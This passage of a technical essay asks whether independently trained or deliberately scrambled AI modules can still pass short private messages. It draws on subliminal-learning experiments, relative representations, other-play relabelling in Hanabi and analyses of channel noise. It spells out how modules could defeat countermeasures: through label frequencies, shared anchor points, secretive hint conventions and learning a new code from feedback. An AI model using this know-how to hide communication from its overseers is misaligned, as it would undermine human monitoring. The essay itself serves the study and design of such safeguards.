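| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A run counts as "successful" here if its student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did for the same pair of models and the same animal. Tang and colleagues trained the controls on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference, and tried dozens of training set-ups. The gain is the student's probability for the animal minus that of the control with the same set-up, in percentage points.

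The medians therefore leave out every run that failed to beat the best control. In Pythia models with different initial weights and data orders, 81% of runs failed, so the typical gain over all runs was even smaller than 0.8 points. But the effect is real, because there were 5,010 successes in that condition and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Among the successful students, 5% gained at least 9.4 points and one gained 61.1. A gain of 0.8 points is also less trivial than it looks, because the untrained Pythia-160M models gave the test animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%.

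In Pythia, students with the same initial weights as the teacher but a different data order gained far more than students with different initial weights. In OLMo, a common initialization made no detectable difference. Using the same model gave a large advantage in both families, so a common initialization is not enough to make two networks interchangeable.

### Why the findings differ

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Blank and colleagues asked whether one fixed direction in a model fits another model's text. A student model in training can adjust many directions at once and pick up any weak statistical link that helps it predict the numbers. Such links could exist even without a common steering vector.

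Tang and colleagues also searched much harder for them. They combined ten teachers for each base model with 30 to 56 student set-ups and looked for unusually strong results. In this main experiment, 47% of runs succeeded for pairs of models that share their initial weights but differ in data order. A side experiment with only one set-up found no transfer between two Pythia models of this kind. They also measured the exact probability the model gave each animal, so they could detect gains too small to show up in a few dozen sampled answers.

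The models and teachers differ too. Tang and colleagues used small models that had no instruction training, and gave the teachers their preferences through fine-tuning. In Pythia, much of the signal was how often each number appeared. When the researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, students built on the same model as their teacher kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. A link between single numbers and animals may be easier for another network to share than a pattern across a whole sequence. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

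Feng and colleagues ran a test closer to Blank and colleagues' setting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a hundred times as many as Blank and colleagues used. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named it in 57–80%. They ran each setting only once, but smaller runs showed the same gap. Together, these results suggest that transfer between separately trained models exists but is usually too weak to notice in an experiment of ordinary size.

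Weak transfer between two networks does not always mean that they have little in common. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately during pretraining. One intermediate version of Pythia-160M was a good teacher for later versions but a poor student of every teacher. Swapping the teacher and the student could change the transfer considerably.

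Transfer between models is much stronger when the data gives them a common vocabulary. In another set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in a comparison of Pythia-160M versions, students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. But these probabilities include the tokens for animal names, which mean the same in both models. When they limited the signal to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 animal names, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

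English text has a similar effect. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove any answer that refers to its preference. Models from other families can still pick up the preference. Feng and colleagues examined data from a teacher that preferred Catholicism and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one row in two hundred. A second language model, used as a judge, rejected about half of a sample of those rows but only 2% of the others. Independent training keeps two modules from developing a private code together, as it did in the concept bottleneck models, but they still share the associations that both learned from human language.

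### From ten thousand examples to one short message

Subliminal learning shows that two networks can share part of a decoder, but the message in these experiments is very large. Suppose a student starts with a probability of 0.8% for dogs, as one of the Pythia models did. Identifying the dog then takes −log₂ 0.008 = 7.0 bits. A gain of 35.3 percentage points, the median for successful students of the same model, reduces this to 1.5 bits, so the training data supplied 5.5 bits about the animal. Gains of 6.0 and 0.8 points correspond to 3.1 bits and 1 bit, respectively. Each student trained on 10,000 sequences. A number from 0 to 999 can carry about 10 bits, so even with one number per sequence the data could carry about 100,000 bits.

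In the experiments where the teacher supplies probabilities, the student needs fewer texts but receives far more data with each one. A few hundred different texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. At every position, the student received probabilities for 50,304 tokens, which would take about 800,000 bits to write out at 16 bits per probability.

The student in these experiments also adjusts its weights over hundreds or thousands of steps, whereas the receiving module in the running example has fixed weights and must act on one label. The results give no evidence that a separately trained model would recognize a goal from a single arbitrary 20-bit string. A direct test would freeze such a receiver, send it one short code from another model, and count how often it chose the intended one of 16 behaviours.

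Even a student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher decodes these traces imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 traits in a category, such as a preference for one of 30 colours. They trained students that started from the same model as the teacher and measured how much the student's probability for each of the 30 traits grew. In 75% of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56%, a trait from the same group did. For example, students of a teacher that preferred emerald shifted more towards green than towards emerald. The transfer became more specific as training continued.

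## Randomized modules: what scrambling breaks and what it leaves

Independently trained modules end up with different internal coordinates by accident, but a designer could also scramble the coordinates deliberately to keep two modules from sharing a private code. At least four measures could do this, and they undermine different premises of the original argument: that both modules hold the catalogue, label it the same way, have a context that narrows the choice, and can find the code in training.

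| Measure | Premise it attacks | Does further joint training restore the code? |
|---|---|---|
| New random initialization of one module | Common labels, and the catalogue itself until retraining | Yes |
| Fixed random relabelling or rotation | Common labels | Yes |
| Fresh secret relabelling in every episode | Common labels, and training's ability to find them | Only a code that relabelling leaves intact |
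| Noise on the channel | None, but fewer bits get through | Yes, with longer messages |

None of these measures touches the receiver's context.

Giving a trained module new random weights erases everything it has learned, so the developer has to train it again. If the two modules then train together, the error signal that passes between them can build new shared labels. The small compression networks also started without shared labels.

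A fixed relabelling disrupts an existing code but does nothing to prevent a new one. A receiver that starts joint training from scratch responds to every label at random, so it makes no difference which label goes with which goal. The same is true of a rotation R under plain gradient descent. The receiver's first layer multiplies an incoming vector x by a weight matrix W, and with the rotation in place it computes WRx. If the entries of W start as independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, WR has the same distribution as W, and each training step changes WR exactly as it would have changed W without the rotation. (Adam, a very common optimizer, treats each coordinate separately, so the match is then only approximate.)

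### Why a secret relabelling blocks the message

Suppose two modules share a code that matches N goals one-to-one with N labels. A scrambler on the channel then replaces each label according to a permutation π, which it draws uniformly from all N! permutations, independently of the goal. Neither module has access to π.

If the sender transmits label i, the receiver gets π(i). For any particular j, exactly (N − 1)! of the permutations turn i into j, so

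P(π(i) = j) = (N − 1)!/N! = 1/N.

This probability is the same for every i, so the received item is independent of the intended one and their mutual information is zero. A different code would not help, because the sender chooses its label without access to π and the result holds for every label. With 16 equally likely goals, the receiver is right one time in 16, the same as with no message.

The proof also shows why joint training cannot restore the code if the scrambler draws a new permutation each time. The expected reward is the same whichever label the sender transmits, so on average the error signal does not push the sender toward any label.

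The guarantee covers only one label per permutation, because reusing a permutation reveals when a label repeats, just as reusing a shuffle did. The full guarantee therefore requires a new permutation for every message. The scrambling also has to cover everything the sender can vary, including whether it sends a message.

### What the receiver can still work out

Scrambling does not affect the context. In the running example, it removes the 4 bits the message would have added, but not the 16 bits from the context.

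With a fixed permutation, the receiver can also learn from how often each label occurs. After the household robot has run enough errands, the most common label must mean recharging and the second most common must mean sweeping. Only the two rarest errands remain indistinguishable, and guessing between them gives an overall error rate of 12.5%. Using a fresh permutation for every message prevents the receiver from learning this way.

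After scrambling, the modules can build a new convention if they can see the results of their messages. Specifying a permutation of 16 items takes log₂ 16! ≈ 44 bits, about as much as eleven 4-bit messages carry. If the receiver learns the right goal after each message, 15 different examples reveal the whole permutation. If it learns only whether it was right, it can still work out the labels one at a time. With k goals still unmatched, it makes (k − 1)/2 mistakes on average before it matches the next label, which adds up to 60 mistakes for all 16. With an unstructured catalogue of 2²⁰ goals, it would make about 275 billion mistakes using the same procedure.

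*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) describes a game in which a convention forms after a single round. Two players each choose one of three identical levers, twice, and score a point whenever they match. In the first round they can only choose at random, so they match a third of the time. If they match, both repeat their choice, and otherwise both switch to the lever neither chose. They therefore always match in the second round, for an expected total of 4/3 points. This fails with only two levers, because after a mismatch there is no unused lever and the players have no way to decide who should switch.

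### A rotation hides more but preserves distances

A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has far more to hide than a permutation of 16 items. The first axis can point in any direction, which takes 4,095 numbers to specify. The second must be at right angles to it, which leaves 4,094, and so on. The total is

4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 free parameters,

or about 134 million bits at 16 bits each.

This secret gives less protection than its size suggests, because a rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged. Anyone with 4,096 linearly independent vectors and their rotated versions can solve for the rotation exactly, and the translation maps described earlier can find a nearly rigid rotation without such pairs.

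The modules can also avoid solving for it. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each item by its similarity to a set of reference points, which they call anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ)).

Here x is a module's vector for the item, each a is its vector for an anchor, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If a rotation R turns x into Rx and a into Ra, the angle between them stays the same, so r(x) does too. Reflections and uniform scaling also leave r(x) unchanged. Both modules need vectors for the same anchors, such as a shared set of 300 sentences.

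Moschella and colleagues tested this on autoencoders, pairs of networks in which an encoder compresses an image to a vector and a decoder rebuilds it. They trained each model from five random seeds, then connected encoders and decoders from different runs without further training. Averaged over four image collections, the squared error (in thousandths) was 100.56 with ordinary coordinates and 8.16 with relative ones. When the encoder and decoder came from the same run, the errors were 1.58 with ordinary coordinates and 2.78 with relative ones. Relative coordinates were therefore slightly worse for networks trained together but far better for networks from different runs. The paper describes the improvement as up to two orders of magnitude, but its figures support the range of 5 to 35 times that *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives for this experiment.

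The original method works much less well between different language models. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, took four small models from the GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma families and tried to match each sentence's representation in one model to the same sentence in another. With random anchors and cosine similarity, they found the right sentence 0.3–10% of the time. They then replaced single anchors with learned mixtures of many examples, and replaced the cosine with

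(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the average of a model's vectors and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. This raised the success rate to 82–96%.

In its exact form, this measure is unaffected by any reversible shift, stretch or rotation of the space. A designer would therefore gain little by stretching a module's space along random axes as well as rotating it. Svendsen and colleagues don't claim that their method survives severe nonlinear distortion. The method also needs more shared examples than the original. In an image test, performance levelled off at roughly 5 to 15 examples per dimension, which would be about 20,000 to 61,000 examples for 4,096 dimensions. *ReLATE* (2026) learns its anchors directly as vectors in each model's space, using images paired with text.

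A message in relative coordinates is still long, taking 4,800 bits with 300 anchors and 16 bits per similarity. A developer could save bits in the long run by using relative coordinates once to match the two catalogues, after which a 20-bit index would work again.

### Training under random relabelling

Research on cooperation between AI agents uses random relabelling as a training method to help agents work with unfamiliar partners, by keeping them from relying on arbitrary conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with ten levers in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each pick a lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but agents from separate training runs usually settle on different ones. Strangers who choose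 at random among the nine score 0.11 on average, whereas strangers who both choose the tenth score 0.9.

Other-play trains agents to find the odd one out. In every episode, meaning one complete run of the task, each agent gets its own random relabelling of the parts of the game that are interchangeable. Training maximizes

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two agents' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling. Hu and colleagues prove that this equals the score when each agent independently plays a random relabelling of its own strategy. A convention based on interchangeable labels therefore earns no more than chance agreement would, and the agents have to rely on whatever relabelling preserves.

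Their main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or rank. The five colours are interchangeable, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways to permute them. The table gives each method's score with a partner from the same training run (self-play) and with a partner from a different run (cross-play). The base algorithms differ between studies, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

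| Study | Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| | Other-play with colours | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Muglich and colleagues | Ordinary | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| | Other-play with colours | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| | Other-play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Relabelling the colours barely lowered self-play scores, so partners could still communicate. They switched to codes that did not depend on particular colours. These codes were probably also easier for people to follow. When 20 board-game players each played with two agents, they averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one. Both agents were versions trained with an extra task, and both had already done well with unfamiliar AI partners.

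Some of the remaining codes were private. One agent trained with other-play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which Hu and colleagues call a secretive convention. Permuting the colours cannot disrupt it, because the message depends on the type of hint, not on which colour it names. Cross-play scores were nearly perfect for the simplest networks and fell as the networks became more complex and learned more varied strategies. Scrambling only the obvious labels may therefore give less protection against more capable modules.

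Muglich and colleagues address this by searching for a broader set of relabellings. They look for changes to observations and actions that turn one successful strategy into another, even if those changes don't preserve the game's rules. Adding these relabellings to training removed many conventions that had survived permuting the colours. The search covers only one-to-one relabellings, so it may miss other kinds of convention.

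### Different seeds, same code

Modules trained separately from different random initializations can still work together. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained Hanabi agents with a bonus for keeping their actions random, then had the trained agents always take their most probable action. In two-player games, making the bonus five times as large raised the score in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together, from 15.45 to 24.45. Self-play scores barely changed, going from 24.51 to 24.48. In three-player games, the larger bonus raised cross-play from 3.57 to 24.28.

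Forkel and colleagues also prove an idealized version of this result. If training follows the exact gradient, the strategy is a table of probabilities, and the bonus is large enough, every initialization leads to the same strategy, which treats interchangeable labels alike. Committing to an arbitrary choice loses some of the bonus, so the trained strategy commits to an action only where the task favours it.

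Differences in software don't make coordination much harder either. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, used 11 variants of the same program to train other-play agents on Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents scored 4.85 on average with partners from a different variant and 4.89 with partners from another run of their own variant. The study covered one game and one basic training algorithm, and left out 11 further variants whose agents played poorly even in self-play.

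If separate training runs reliably produce the same code, an auditor can train another agent by the same method and use it to interpret the messages.

### Noise lowers capacity but leaves side information intact

Channel noise makes some symbols arrive wrong but doesn't change the modules' labels. Shannon proved in 1948 that a noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which a sender can make errors arbitrarily rare by coding over long blocks. If the channel flips each bit with probability p, the capacity is 1 − h(p) bits per transmitted bit, the same factor as for a noisy shared string. For p = 10%, this is 0.53.

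Channel noise doesn't change the conditional entropy H(X|Y), which depends only on how the goals are related to the context. The sender can reduce each goal to about 4 bits by binning and then add an error-correcting code, for a total of 4/0.53 = 7.5 transmitted bits per goal over long sequences. Without the context, the sender would need 37.7 bits per goal on the same channel. Both figures are 1.9 times as high as on a clean channel, so the context still cuts the message to a fifth of its length. The earlier estimate of 25 bits for a hash with a noisy shared string also applies here for a single goal with a 1% failure rate, because it doesn't matter where the errors enter.

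To reduce the saving itself, a designer would have to add noise to the receiver's observations. If the household robot's battery light were wrong 10% of the time, the light would save 0.53 bits per errand instead of 1, and the message would need 1.22 bits instead of 0.75. But the robot would have less reliable information about its battery.

Noise added to activations must be very strong to reduce a wide channel's capacity to a few bits. With Gaussian noise, each number can carry ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S is the average power of the signal and N is that of the noise. If S and N are equal, 4,096 numbers can still carry 2,048 bits per use. Reducing the capacity to 4 bits would require noise with about 740 times the power of the signal.

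Noise during joint training can also encourage the division of knowledge that makes short messages possible. *MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained robot controllers in which a "boss" module sends signals to "worker" modules for parts such as legs. Each worker also observes the joints it controls. *MeMo* added Gaussian noise to the boss's signals while the whole system learned to imitate an expert controller, so the workers had to produce the right movements from unreliable instructions.

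The workers trained with noise took over more of the coordination between joints and responded strongly to only a few directions in the boss's signal, whereas workers trained without noise responded about equally to most of them. When the researchers moved the workers from a six-legged robot to a twelve-legged one and trained a new boss, the system learned about twice as fast as the best alternative. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues wanted reusable parts and did not measure bits. But a designer might add noise to prevent an arrangement much like this one, in which the receiver can already walk and needs only a few numbers from the sender.

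### What scrambling costs

The independence proof applies to every code that uses the scrambled labels, including the one the designer intended. Forkel and colleagues use a small game to measure the resulting loss. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off without losing points. Bob sees the light and guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. A pair that has agreed on what the light means scores 10. If a random relabelling swaps "on" and "off" half the time, the light is useless, and Alice's best option is to give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, which leaves 7. If showing it takes 8 points, the pair gets 2. Either player can also end the game and take 1 point, and in the 8-point version, agents trained with a large randomness bonus settled for that.

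Scrambling therefore does little harm when the modules have another efficient way to communicate, as they do in Hanabi. The result was much worse in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which the players have different information. Muglich and colleagues found that training with their learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but lowered the self-play score from 162.33 to 27.81. In the running example, the alternative to a 20-bit pointer is a 65,536-bit description, and a secret rotation would garble even that unless the modules shared reference points.

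A designer could exempt, say, 16 labels from scrambling and publish a fixed meaning for each. But 16 labels carry 4 bits per use, as many as the private code needed when both modules had the context. Joint training could still give these labels additional meanings that depend on the context, even with all other labels scrambled. Training the receiver separately on the published meanings would prevent that, but it could lose as much accuracy as the independently trained concept models did when their concepts left out part of the task.
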